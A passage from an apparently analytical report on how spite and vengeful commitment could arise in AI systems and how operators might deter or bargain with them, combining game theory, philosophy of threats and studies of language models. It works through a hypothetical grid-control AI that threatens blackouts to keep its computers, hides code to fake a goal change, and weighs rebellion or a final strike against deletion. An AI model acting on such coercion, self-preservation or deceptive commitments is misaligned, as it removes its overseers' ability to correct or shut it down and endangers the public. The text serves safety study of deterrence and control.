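### How a taste for revenge could evolve

Frank thought that natural selection could have produced such emotions in people because they bring material benefits to those who have them. In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari put this kind of argument into mathematical form. In their approach, an agent acts on its preferences, but its material payoff determines how many descendants it has. A preference for revenge can then spread even though the agents that have it aren't trying to have more descendants.

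Suppose a large population of defenders plays our game, half of them are vengeful, and each defender's payoff is its number of offspring. If attackers can see who is vengeful, they attack only the selfish defenders. The vengeful ones get 8 each and the selfish ones 3, so vengefulness spreads.

Now suppose attackers can't tell the two types apart. If fewer than 40% of defenders are vengeful, retaliation is too rare to deter attackers, so they attack everyone. A selfish defender gives way and gets 3, while a vengeful one retaliates and gets 0, so vengefulness dies out. If more than 40% are vengeful, nobody attacks deliberately and both types get 8, because the vengeful defenders protect the selfish ones too. But whenever somebody attacks by mistake, a vengeful defender gets 3 less than a selfish one, so the vengeful share slowly falls to 40% and deliberate attacks begin.

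In *Evolution of Preferences*, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) proved more generally that if players cannot observe each other's preferences, evolution can settle only on outcomes that would also be equilibria among players who cared only about their material payoffs. A rare vengeful type then cannot make others treat it better.

Vengefulness may spread even if attackers recognise it only some of the time. If they recognise a vengeful defender with probability p, and attack everyone they don't recognise as vengeful, a rare vengeful defender can expect 8p while a selfish one gets 3, so vengefulness spreads if p is above 37.5%. It also has to be hard to fake, since a selfish defender that only looked angry would be protected without ever bearing the losses of revenge. Frank thought that faces and voices reveal human emotions well enough to meet this condition. Training that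 pits AI systems against each other might favour spite for the same reason, if the systems can detect it in their opponents.

### Whether carrying out the threat can be rational

A selfish agent has no reason to retaliate when retaliating would gain it nothing, but an automatic device or vengeful feelings can cause retaliation anyway. Philosophers have argued about whether an agent needs such a device or feelings, or whether a good reason to make a threat could also be a reason to carry it out.

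Kavka imagines a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, since its enemy would probably discover a bluff. The intention would very likely prevent the attack, and retaliation would not do much more harm than the attack itself. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people for no good purpose. Kavka admits that few real situations are like this, because bluffing is usually a promising option.

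The first of Kavka's three conclusions is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This follows if people should do whatever is most useful when a catastrophe is at stake, at least if the risk of doing something evil is small. Forming the intention to retaliate is useful because it probably prevents the attack, but retaliating after an attack is not useful. Most moral philosophers have assumed that intending to do wrong is itself wrong. Kavka replies that an intention normally matters because of the act it leads to, whereas this one matters mainly because of its effect on the enemy.

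Kavka's second conclusion is that a good and rational person can't form the intention to retaliate. A good person regards the moral case against retaliation as decisive, and a rational person doesn't intend to do what she has decisive reasons not to do. She can vow to retaliate, but the vow doesn't change her reasons. From this Kavka draws his third conclusion, that it may be right for her to corrupt herself. She might enter a re-education programme in the hope of becoming someone who prefers revenge to the lives of innocent people.

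The same problem arises for a selfish agent, with its own interests in place of morality. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out the answer that the philosopher David Gauthier gave in 1984. It has three premises:

- Intending to retaliate serves the agent's ends better than not intending to.
- An intention that serves the agent's ends best is rational.
- An agent can rationally intend only what it would be rational to do.

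If all three are true, retaliating is rational, even though the act itself leaves the agent worse off. Gauthier thought that a rational agent chooses the most useful disposition and then acts on it, instead of choosing the most useful act each time. In our game, such an agent would retaliate and get 0 instead of 3. But if its operators knew how it reasoned, they would leave its computers alone and it would get 8.

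Another philosopher, Mark Vorobej, reversed the argument. The most useful disposition before an attack is to retaliate, but after an attack it is to give way, so an agent that always has the most useful disposition would change its mind once the threat had failed. If retaliating is irrational, and an agent can rationally intend only what it would be rational to do, then it can't rationally intend to retaliate. Gauthier could answer that the useful disposition is one the agent never reconsiders. MacIntosh objects that after the attack the agent has good reason to become one that does reconsider.

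Lewis rejects the third premise, which both Gauthier and Vorobej accept. He says that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so we can approve of the first and condemn the second. If the threat fails, the intention that the agent was right to form may cause it to retaliate, which it should not do. Lewis calls the people who would launch the missiles a mixture of good and evil and leaves any overall verdict to God.

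Lewis also thought the puzzle had nothing to do with real nuclear policy. After a large attack, a president wouldn't know how much of the country was left or whether striking the enemy's remaining missiles might save it. So he could plan to retaliate only if retaliation seemed useful, and the chance that it would seem useful to him would be frightening enough to deter an attack. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, disagrees, and thinks governments did at times have a policy of pure retaliation, though perhaps not consistently.

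Ten years after defending such threats, Gauthier gave up much of his position in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He still thought that a farmer who promises to help with a neighbour's harvest in return for help with her own has reason to keep her word, because even after helping she is better off than if she had never promised. This isn't true of someone who carries out a threat that has failed. In our game, the system would have had 3 if it had never made the threat, and it will have 0 if it carries the threat out.

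Gauthier made an exception for threats that belong to a policy. A company that always punishes price-cutting may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than without the policy. He thought this exception did not cover an "apocalyptic threat", which would harm the agent more than the whole policy benefits it, so a rational agent could not sincerely make one.

But a threat of self-destruction is not always apocalyptic in this sense. Suppose the grid system has already made nine successful threats, each worth 5 units, and the tenth fails. If it retaliates, it loses a future worth 3 units but keeps the calculations it has already done, which are worth 45. By Gauthier's test, retaliating could still be rational. An agent that considers only the future would ignore the 45 units and give way.

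MacIntosh proposes another solution, in which the agent changes what it wants. He argues that if having a preference for retaliation would serve the agent's present preferences, it's rational to acquire one and then to act on it. Lewis had answered a similar suggestion by arguing that retaliation would then satisfy the implanted desire without serving the agent's desires as a whole.

To predict what the grid system would do, we need to know how it makes decisions, but we don't have to decide who is right about rationality. The system would carry out its threat if it keeps to its plans, as Gauthier's agent did in 1984, but not if it reconsiders after every event, as Vorobej's agent does.

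### Whether machines can commit themselves

People find it hard to bind themselves in this way because they can't choose their desires directly or open their minds for others to inspect. A computer program might be able to do both.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay by researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a program called FairBot that plays the prisoner's dilemma against other programs. The players can read each other's code, so they don't have to trust each other's word. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if their programmers wrote them in different languages. Similarly, a program that was certain to retaliate could show its opponent the code that made it certain.

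A system might also rewrite its own goals. Steve Omohundro suggested in 2008 that an AI system could "add a term which encourages revenge even if it is costly" to its utility function, then show it to its opponent. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström develop this idea in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), arguing that a system has reason to change its goal if the change would serve its existing goal. This usually requires that the system cares how others treat it and that they can see at least part of what it wants.

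A system with no spite can have a selfish reason to become vengeful. The operators base their decision on what they think it will want after they have taken its computers. If they can see that it still wants only to calculate, they know it will give way, so merely acting vengeful won't deter them. But suppose it visibly acquires a spite weight above 0.3 towards anyone who takes its computers. The operators then leave it alone, and it gets 8 instead of 3 by its old goal.

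Miller and colleagues point out that the system would do even better if it could pretend to change its goal. It might hide a program that later restores the old one. If the operators took the computers, the program would run, and the system would give way and keep its 3 units. Operators who suspect this will doubt the threat, so the system needs hard-to-fake evidence that the change is real. The ability to rewrite itself also makes its reputation less valuable, because after breaking its word it could regain others' trust by changing its goals.

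These arguments assume that the system has a utility function that it can edit and others can read, but today's language models contain no such explicit function. A model that wanted to become vengeful would probably have to arrange further training for itself and hope that it worked, like the person in Kavka's re-education programme. Publishing its weights wouldn't prove to others that it had become vengeful, because nobody can yet predict a large neural network's decisions from its weights.

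The essay on If Anyone Builds It objects to a bargain in which humans allow an AI system to become far more intelligent in return for a share of what it gains. It argues that even if the system could bind itself to the bargain, humans could not tell whether it had done so or was lying, hallucinating or mistaken about itself. The system also could not easily speak for the more capable system it would become. The researchers think that two superintelligent systems might read each other well enough to make such a deal, but that humans could not take part.

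The objection also applies to threats, but it is less damaging to them. The humans in that bargain would need to be very sure that the system would keep its word, because their whole future would depend on it. The grid operators, however, will leave the computers alone if they think the chance of retaliation is above 40%, and they might think so because they can't tell what the system would do.

A system can also avoid the problem by keeping its commitment outside its neural network. It might write twenty lines of ordinary code that cause a blackout if its computers go offline. Any programmer could check what the code did. But operators who know where the code is may be able to delete it, and they would learn from even a vague threat that the system was dangerous. The system would have to prove that the code existed without helping them remove it.

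### How an agent without spite ends in mutual destruction

Suppose the system does install a trigger that it can't switch off. If the threat works perfectly, the system gets 8 units and never harms anyone. If the trigger has a probability e of going off by mistake, the system can expect 8(1 − e) units, compared with 3 without a trigger. Installing the trigger therefore serves the system's own goal as long as e is below 62.5%. A selfish system could rationally accept a more than 50% chance of destroying itself and its operators, even though it would gain nothing from the destruction.

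A much smaller risk can add up. If a network fault that looks like an attack has a 1% chance each year of setting off the trigger, the chance of at least one such accident in 50 years is about 39%. The system might reduce the danger by programming the trigger to cause the blackout only half the time. Taking the computers would then be worth 5 to the operators, still less than 6, and half of the false alarms would do no harm.

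The trigger can also work as the system intended and still destroy both sides. Suppose the operators think there is only a 30% chance that the threat is real. Taking the computers seems worth 7 to them, so they go ahead, and the blackout follows. Their decision was reasonable given the evidence they had. The system may regret the threat by then, but that makes no difference if it can't switch off the trigger.

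Incompatible commitments have the same result. Miller and colleagues describe two agents who must agree how to divide $100 or get nothing. An agent that has visibly changed its goals so that it can't bear to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent. If both have made that change, neither can accept the other's offer, and both get nothing. Similarly, the operators might adopt a rule requiring them to immediately disconnect any system that threatens them, while the system installs its trigger. Each commitment is meant to make the other side back down, but if neither side learns of the other's in time, the system makes its threat, the operators disconnect it, and the blackout begins.

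The system installed the trigger to keep its computers, and its spite weight was zero throughout. Investigators who found the trigger afterwards might mistakenly conclude that the system had wanted revenge.

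## Bargaining with a spiteful agent and deterring it

If the operators and the grid system both expect a ruinous fight over the computers, they could agree to divide them instead. The political scientist James Fearon made the general argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is normally a bargaining range, a set of settlements that both prefer to war. Fearon argued that rational leaders may still fight because one side hides how strong or determined it is, because one side has no way to commit itself to an agreement, or because the dispute is over something that nobody can split.

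His argument assumes that each side dislikes its own losses and doesn't care about the other's. A spiteful agent benefits from the damage a war does to its enemy.

### How spite narrows the range

The following derivation is an illustration, not a published result. Let the computers be worth 1 in total. Under a settlement, the system gets a share x and the operators get 1 − x. If they fight, the system wins all the computers with probability p, and fighting reduces the system's payoff by cA and the operators' payoff by cB. A selfish system accepts any share above p − cA, and selfish operators will let it have any share below p + cB. The range of shares that both sides accept therefore has width cA + cB, the total value that fighting would waste. If p = 0.5 and cA = cB = 0.1, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

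Now let the system have a spite weight of s and the operators a weight of t. The system prefers to settle if

x − s(1 − x) > (p − cA) − s(1 − p − cB)

which rearranges to

x > p − (cA − s × cB)/(1 + s)

By the same reasoning, the operators prefer to settle if

x < p + (cB − t × cA)/(1 + t)

Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one gives the width of the range:

(cA + cB)(1 − st)/((1 + s)(1 + t))

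If each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the bargaining range is 0.2 wide without spite, 0.1 if one side has a spite weight of 1, and zero if both do.

If only one side is spiteful, the range of deals both would accept narrows but never disappears, because st is still zero. The range also shifts in the spiteful side's favour. A system with s = 1 accepts no less than 0.5 of the computers, and one with s = 3 no less than 0.55, while selfish operators would still concede up to 0.6 to avoid a fight. If the fight would destroy everything, so that the costs add up to 1, the system's minimum share is s/(1 + s), as in the ultimatum game.

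When both sides are spiteful, the bargaining range closes once the product of their spite weights, st, reaches 1, as it does with weights of 2 and 0.5. At that point their interests are exactly opposed. When st is above 1, there are some divisions that both sides would rather fight than accept. With s = t = 2, the system demands at least 0.53 and the operators offer at most 0.47. Tripling each side's cost of fighting to 0.3 raises the system's minimum demand to 0.6 and lowers the operators' maximum offer to 0.4. More destructive weapons normally widen the bargaining range, but they push two very spiteful sides further apart.

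A malicious player is the limiting case. As s grows, the lowest share that the system will accept rises towards p + cB, the most that selfish operators will give. In the limit, the only possible settlement gives the operators exactly what they would get by fighting, so they gain nothing by negotiating. If the operators are even slightly spiteful themselves, no settlement is acceptable to both sides.

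Hidden spite can cause a fight even when a settlement exists. Suppose selfish operators can make one offer to a system that is either selfish and accepts no less than 0.4, or spiteful with s = 3 and accepts no less than 0.55. Offering 0.55 guarantees peace and leaves the operators with 0.45. Offering 0.4 leaves them with 0.6 if the system is selfish, but if it is spiteful, it fights and their expected payoff is 0.4. The low offer is better for them whenever the chance that the system is selfish exceeds 25%, so they could reasonably accept almost a 75% risk of a fight. The spiteful system can't prevent this by announcing its spite, because a selfish system would make the same announcement to get a better offer.

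Indivisible stakes are also a bigger problem when the bargaining range is narrow. Suppose the computers are in eight equal halls that can't be split. Without spite, both sides would accept four halls each. If the system has s = 3, four halls (a share of 0.5) are too few for the system, and five (0.625) are too many for the operators. The system could take five halls and make a side payment to the operators from the proceeds, but this would work only if they trusted it to pay.

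### Malicious players in networks and auctions

Computer scientists have studied how much damage malicious players do when many users share a network. In 2006, Thomas Moscibroda, Stefan Schmid and Roger Wattenhofer introduced a measure called the price of malice. *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008) uses a similar definition. For a single game, this is the ordinary users' cost in the worst equilibrium with malicious players, divided by their cost in the worst equilibrium without them. If cost is measured as average delay, and malice raises it from 10 minutes to 15, the price of malice is 1.5.

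Moscibroda and his colleagues applied it to a game in which computer owners decide whether to pay for antivirus software. A virus starts at a random computer and spreads to unprotected neighbours. Malicious owners usually make everyone else worse off, but they can help if the selfish owners are very cautious. Fear then leads the selfish owners to buy protection they would otherwise have skipped, which also shields their neighbours.

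Gairing found that malice can also reduce delays in some traffic games where each player has some probability of being malicious. Moshe Babaioff, Robert Kleinberg and Christos Papadimitriou had already shown in 2007 that the price of malice, which they defined slightly differently, can be negative in some networks. Selfish users delay each other by crowding onto the same routes, so a malicious player that scares them off a crowded route can leave them better off.

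Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan (2009), in *The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games*, asked what a malicious player would do against a coordinator who directs all the other traffic. Their main result can be illustrated with a thousand lorries that have to cross a valley. The motorway always takes 60 minutes. The back road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of lorries that use it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them do. A coordinator in charge of all the lorries would send half each way, for an average of 45 minutes.

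Suppose a malicious player controls 200 of the lorries and wants to delay the other 800 as much as possible. Its best plan is to send all 200 down the back road, and the coordinator's best response is to send 400 lorries each way. The back road then carries 600 lorries and takes 36 minutes, so the average trip for the coordinator's lorries rises to 48 minutes. The malicious lorries all take 36 minutes, the fastest trip available, and selfish drivers would have chosen the same road.

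Chakrabarty and colleagues proved that on any set of parallel roads whose travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, a malicious player can do no more harm than a crowd of selfish drivers. If it controls a fraction α of the traffic, it multiplies the coordinator's cost by at most 1 + α/2. With α = 0.2, the increase is at most 10%, and in the example it is about 7%. They note that the malicious player could adopt a self-destructive strategy but doesn't need to.

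The result depends on the shape of the network. If we add a route that runs along every road, the malicious player's best plan is to send all its traffic that way, and the damage grows with the number of roads. No selfish driver would choose such a long trip, so here the malicious player does give up its own interests. Extreme spite therefore leads to self-sacrifice when self-sacrifice does more harm than the alternatives, as it did in the final-strike model.

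Spite has a more regular effect in auctions. John Morgan, Ken Steiglitz and George Reis found in 2003 that spiteful bidders offer more than the object is worth to them in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Felix Brandt, Tuomas Sandholm and Yoav Shoham found the same a few years later. A selfish bidder in such an auction should bid what the object is worth to them. But the loser's bid sets the winner's price, so a spiteful bidder who expects to lose can hurt the winner by bidding higher. In Levine's auction, by contrast, a buyer had no way to hurt anyone.

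Suppose the grid system and one rival are bidding for a batch of computers. Each has a private valuation that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each has a spite weight of 0.5. In equilibrium, a bidder with a valuation of v bids 25 + 0.75v, so a system that values the computers at 40 bids 55. If the rival values them at 50, it bids 62.5, wins, and pays the system's bid of 55, which is 5 more than they are worth to it. If the rival values them at 35 instead, the system wins and pays 51.25 for computers it values at 40. Spite raises the seller's average revenue from about 33 to 50.

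### What deters a final strike

If no settlement is possible, the operators have to make the system prefer holding back without one. We found that the system makes a final strike if sH > (b + sh)/(1 − dq), where H is the harm the strike does, b and h are the monthly gain and monthly harm if it holds back, d is the discount factor, and q is its chance of lasting another month. The operators can therefore discourage a strike by reducing H, raising b, or raising q. (Letting the system do more harm each month would also work, but that defeats the purpose.)

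Raising q means making a well-behaved system safer, which seems a strange thing to do for a machine that may be hostile. It works because deletion deters only as far as it depends on what the system does. To show this, let r be the chance that the system survives the month in which it strikes, perhaps because the operators blame a storm. If it can strike only once, it strikes when

sH > (b + sh)(1 − dr)/(1 − dq)

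If r equals q, the two brackets cancel, and the system compares the strike only with what it would gain this month. The table shows how much harm a strike must do for the system to choose it, with s = 2, b = h = 1 and d = 0.99.

| Survives a month of good behaviour (q) | Survives the month of a strike (r) | Harm needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 75 |
| 99% | 50% | 38 |
| 50% | 0% | 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
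| 99% | 99% | 1.5 |

Nervous operators who delete half their systems every month, however those systems behave, lower the threshold from 75 to 3. They would do better to spend the same effort on identifying culprits, which raises the threshold from 38 to 75.

The mildest kind of spite is easy to control in this way. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (Brice, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that put their own goals first and harm others only when it costs them nothing. In one example, Alice, Bob and Charlie exchange items indefinitely. Charlie could help Alice cheat Bob, but Bob would then stop trading with both of them, and Charlie would lose more than he gained. Any loss is enough to deter such an agent, as long as it expects the trading to continue. If Charlie knew this was the last exchange, he would have no reason to refuse Alice.

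Rewards become less effective as spite increases. Suppose the operators give the system an extra unit a month as long as it behaves. With q = 0.99 and r = 0, this raises the threshold by about 25 if s = 2, by about 0.5 if s = 100, and not at all if the system is malicious.

Strategists distinguish between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains that punishment makes the attacker worse off even if the attack succeeds, as economic sanctions do, while denial makes the attack more likely to fail, as arming a threatened ally does. The essay cites research suggesting that credible denial is more stable and less likely to escalate. For a malicious attacker, the two are almost the same, because the only thing it can lose is the harm it hopes to do.

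The operators could practise denial by splitting the grid into ten regions, each with its own controller, so that no single system could black out more than one region. If a national blackout does 500 units of harm, a regional one does 50, which is below the threshold of 75. Ten systems with the same goal might still strike together, however. The operators could also keep spare transformers to shorten any blackout, or require an engineer to approve large changes.

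If these measures only make a strike less likely to succeed, they may have to be very effective to deter it. A system with a threshold of 75 would attempt a 500-unit blackout if its chance of success were above 15%. With s = 100 and no other way to do harm, it would try at 0.1%. But denial is useful even when it doesn't deter an attacker. Reducing the chance of success from 50% to 5% cuts the expected damage by 90%, whatever the system's goals.

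### Trading with AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving advanced AI systems more to lose by letting them make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They reason that under present law an AI company would delete or retrain any system whose goals differed from its own. A system that expects this whatever it does has nothing to fear from further penalties, just as a criminal who already faces execution has no reason to avoid another murder.

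They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs. Each side can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If neither does, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

A right not to be deleted would not reliably solve this, according to Salib and Goldstein. In their model of such a right, humans can still exploit an obedient AI, which gives humans 3,500 and the AI 1,500. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 by rebelling. If humans left the AI alone instead, it would do better by attacking, because it would get 5,000 rather than 3,000. Slightly different payoffs would also bring the conflict back, and humans can't credibly promise to respect the right as AIs become more capable.

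Spite would make this peace even more fragile. If we add a spite weight s to their figures, obedience is worth 1,500 − 3,500s to the AI and rebellion is worth 1,000 − 1,000s, so the AI rebels if s is above 0.2.

Salib and Goldstein hope that trade can keep humans and AIs from destroying each other. No court could enforce a treaty between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. But courts could enforce many small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. As the gains accumulate, each side would benefit more from keeping its trading partner than from destroying it. AIs that owned property would also have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could begin to deter them.

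This mechanism works much less well on a spiteful AI, which counts its partner's gains as losses. Suppose trade raises the value of peace to 10,000 for each side. A selfish AI would prefer this to the 5,000 it could get by attacking. For a spiteful AI, peace is worth 10,000 − 10,000s, so it attacks if s is above 0.5. At s = 1 the two sides' gains cancel out, and no amount of equally shared trade would make peace attractive. The humans could offer the AI a larger share, but it would want at least s/(1 + s) of the gains from any bargain, and a malicious AI would want all of them.

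The proposal has difficulties even with selfish AIs. With payoffs of 10,000 each for peaceful trade, each side does best to leave a peaceful opponent alone, but it still does best to attack an attacker. Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each side must still believe that the other will choose peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions about the payoffs would produce a different game. They also limit their argument to moderately powerful systems, because a system that could easily overpower humanity might not need anything from it. A less powerful system could use wealth to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein reply that where these rights would make any difference, they would on balance reduce the danger.

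### Paying systems that dislike risk

A system that expects to conquer the world may want an enormous payment for giving up the attempt. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity and thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, only an offer of more than half the universe's resources would buy its cooperation. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes to avoid this by training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests the utility function

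u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars. The first $100 is worth about 0.63 to such a system, the second $100 about 0.23, and all the wealth in the universe never more than 1.

Suppose this system has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, will have nothing if it fails, and thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay what they promise. Rebellion has an expected utility of almost exactly 0.5. An offer of x dollars has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x is about $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that equals roughly 10 cents a day. A system 10,000 times less averse to risk would need $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which the developers might be able to afford if its work were valuable enough. If each copy cares only about its own income, the developers have to pay every copy.

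The payments are so small because the system cares more about the probability of being paid than about the amount. This also makes it harder for rivals to outbid the developers. If the system thinks an outsider is only 50% likely to pay, it will prefer a 51% chance of $394 from its developers to anything the outsider offers. For the same reason, payment fails if the system thinks it is more likely to win a rebellion than to be paid. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful systems might be in this position, but expects weaker ones to come first and suggests paying those to reveal their goals and help with safety research.

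Making a system more risk-averse does not always make it safer. An extremely risk-averse system might prefer a near-certain $10 from stealing to a larger but less certain payment for work. Forethought also warns that a risk-averse system devoted to human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of a worse fate. Developers can train a system only on fairly small gambles, so it may behave differently when it has a real chance to take over. Forethought reports that in initial experiments, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomical stakes, though researchers could only describe those stakes to the models.

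Spite creates a further problem, because a spiteful system may value harm more than any payment. Suppose the grid system values payments by Forethought's formula and a blackout at 2 on the same scale. A 50% chance of causing one is worth 1 to it, which no payment can match because the formula puts an upper limit on the value of money. That same limit makes a selfish system cheap to satisfy. If the blackout were worth only 0.5, about $68 would be enough, so the proposal could still work on a mildly spiteful system.

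Developers would also have to decide what the system could buy. Forethought would let it spend its wages as it likes, subject to some vetting for safety. A system that wants paperclips could buy them, but a malicious system would want to spend the money on hurting people. The wages would be worthless to it unless the vetting let such spending through, in which case the developers would be funding the harm.

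### Whether the system responds to costs

MIRI gives seven conditions for successful deterrence. The unwanted act must cross a red line that the deterring side can monitor and communicate clearly. The other side must believe that the deterring side is able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened cost must outweigh what the other side would gain from the act, and the other side must respond sufficiently to costs and benefits. MIRI drew up the list to assess a proposal for the United States and China to threaten each other's most dangerous AI projects with sabotage, but the conditions also apply to the grid system.

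The last of them doesn't require perfect rationality. MIRI asks only that the party take costs and consequences into account. A language model whose behaviour changes with the wording of its instructions might fail this test, and so might a system that doesn't understand that the operators would delete it after a blackout. Reducing what such a system can do is safer than threatening it.

A malicious system could easily pass the test. It might calculate the consequences of every option and drop a plan as soon as it found one that would do more harm. Deletion fails to deter it because the system considers deletion too small a loss, so the sixth condition is not met. The operators would therefore be wrong to assume that they can deter any system that plans carefully.

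A spiteful system could also exploit the red line. MIRI describes how states use salami slicing, advancing in steps too small to justify retaliation. The grid system could do the same by causing small outages that look like accidents. If the operators treat every outage as an attack, they will delete innocent systems, and the risk of deletion will again depend less on conduct. But if they ignore small outages, they allow the harm that gives a spiteful system a reason to wait.

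The conditions are matters of degree, since even a doubtful threat can deter, as it did in the earlier game over the computers. MIRI makes the related point that states might give up a project with a large expected gain because they dislike the risk of failure, though fear or ambition could instead lead them to take risks they would normally avoid.

Operators can test repeatedly what deters an AI system, which governments cannot do with a rival country. They could put copies of the grid system in simulated control rooms, vary the penalty for causing a blackout, and count how many copies attack. If fewer attack as the penalty rises, the system responds to penalties. If the number stays the same, the penalties may be too small, or the copies may have noticed that they are in a simulation.

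## How an AI system could become spiteful, and what tests show

So far we have given the grid system various spite weights without asking how it could become spiteful. Its developers probably wouldn't want it to be, so the trait would have to emerge from training by accident. Macé and colleagues proposed four ways this could happen. Training could favour spite because it makes other agents give way, or because an agent ranked against others can improve its position by harming them. A system could also copy spite from people, or generalise badly from training meant to teach something else. These were conjectures in 2023, but later experiments on language models bear on several of them.

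### Spite that makes others give way

A visible desire for revenge can protect an agent, as it did when the operators left a vengeful system's computers alone. Macé and colleagues think training could select for spite for the same reason. They especially worry about games with strategic substitution, where one player's boldness makes boldness less attractive to the other. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head straight for each other, and the surer you are that I won't swerve, the more reason you have to swerve.

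In an invented example, a developer trains AI agents by pairing them at random to sell computing time. The price of a unit is 12 minus the total number of units the pair sells. Two selfish agents sell 4 units each at a price of 4, so each earns 16. Now suppose one agent has a spite weight of 0.5 and its rival can see this. The spiteful agent sells about 5.1 units, because pushing down the price also hurts its rival, and the rival does best to cut back to about 3.4. The spiteful agent then earns about 17.6 and the rival about 11.8.

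If the developer keeps the agents that earn the most, spite spreads until about 87% of them are spiteful. Beyond that point selfish agents do slightly better, because two spiteful agents sell so much that they earn only 11.5 each. At 87%, the average agent earns about 12.3, compared with 16 when all the agents were selfish. But spite doesn't spread if the agents can't detect it in each other. A rival that expects a selfish opponent keeps selling 4 units, and a spiteful agent that sells 5 against it earns only 15, instead of the 16 a selfish agent would earn.

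A reputation for spite also protects an agent only if its opponents tend to back down, and today's language models may not. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. When one model took an action at the nuclear level, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Such a reputation would therefore give little protection against them, though they might learn to back down with practice.

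Macé and colleagues suggest removing games with strategic substitution from training. This could disadvantage a system that shares human values, because rivals that thought it less spiteful might offer it worse deals. In the earlier bargaining model, removing a spite weight of 1 lowered the smallest share the system would accept from 0.5 to 0.4. Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be small, since rivals would first have to notice the change. They also think removing these games matters most when a system turns out not to share human values, in which case we would have less reason to mind if others could exploit it.

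### Ranking agents against each other

Competition can also reward harm directly, whether or not anyone can see an agent's motives. Developers might reward an agent for its own score minus the average score of its rivals. With one rival, taking a point from it raises the reward as much as gaining a point, so the reward has a spite weight of 1. With a hundred rivals, the weight on each is only 0.01, much as an animal in a large population gains little by harming others at random. But an attack that takes a point from each of the hundred still raises the reward by a full point. Training in large groups would therefore weaken the incentive to harm a single rival, but not the incentive to harm all of them at once.

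An agent that developers reward for defeating its rivals may come to value the reward rather than the defeats. Such an agent would lose interest in hurting others once doing so no longer earned a reward, while a spiteful agent would keep hurting them.

Developers could avoid the problem by judging each agent on how well it performs, not on whether it beats the others. They could also reward agents for helping each other, or replace contests that one side must lose with tasks that teach the same skills. Macé and colleagues make an exception for some safety methods that depend on these contests, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. They also recognise that developers are unlikely to adopt a remedy that makes their systems much less capable.

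Some evidence suggests that rivalry affects models that have already finished training. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) told eight language models that they were being scored alongside a peer, and some gave up points to lower the peer's score. The study doesn't show whether competition during training caused this behavior.

### Copying people

Language models learn from human writing and often from human demonstrations. If a demonstrator retaliates even when it does her no good, a system that developers reward for matching her behaviour may learn to value retaliation. It may also copy people's mistakes. Macé and colleagues mention that negotiators often assume one side can gain only what the other loses, when both could do better.

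In the ultimatum game, models reproduce some human reactions. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) induced sadness or disgust in models before offering them less than half of a sum of money. Most of the models then rejected more of these offers, as sad or disgusted people do, but the paper warns that models may have learned this pattern from published accounts of the game. In *Outraged AI* (2025), models watched one player treat another unfairly, then decided whether to pay to punish the offender. The paper concluded that the models put emotion ahead of cost. This looks more like a wish to avenge someone else than a general wish to do harm.

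Other results fit the copying account less well. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most models preferred equal splits when dividing money, and estimated that they disliked inequality more than people in experiments usually do. Describing the situation differently in the prompt could shift these preferences. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, varied the stakes in the ultimatum game and whether the other player was a human or an AI. Models differed from each other, but their choices were predictable given these two conditions. A single spite weight for all language models would therefore mean very little.

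In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models played in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens a round, and every token put into a shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Players could then pay to fine each other, which took tokens from the player fined. Such fines are usually described as being for players who contribute too little, but the models fined other players instead. The models that did this most began in the first round, before anyone had fined them, so they weren't retaliating for earlier fines. Whether the fine was called a "fee" or a "punishment" didn't explain the behaviour either. The models may have misunderstood what the fines were for.

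To keep models from copying spite, developers could filter the training data and tell demonstrators how to behave in disputes. But if they filtered out all retaliation, the system might be unable to deter anyone. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes. That would require a reliable way to distinguish useful punishment from spite, which nobody has yet.

### Faulty generalisation

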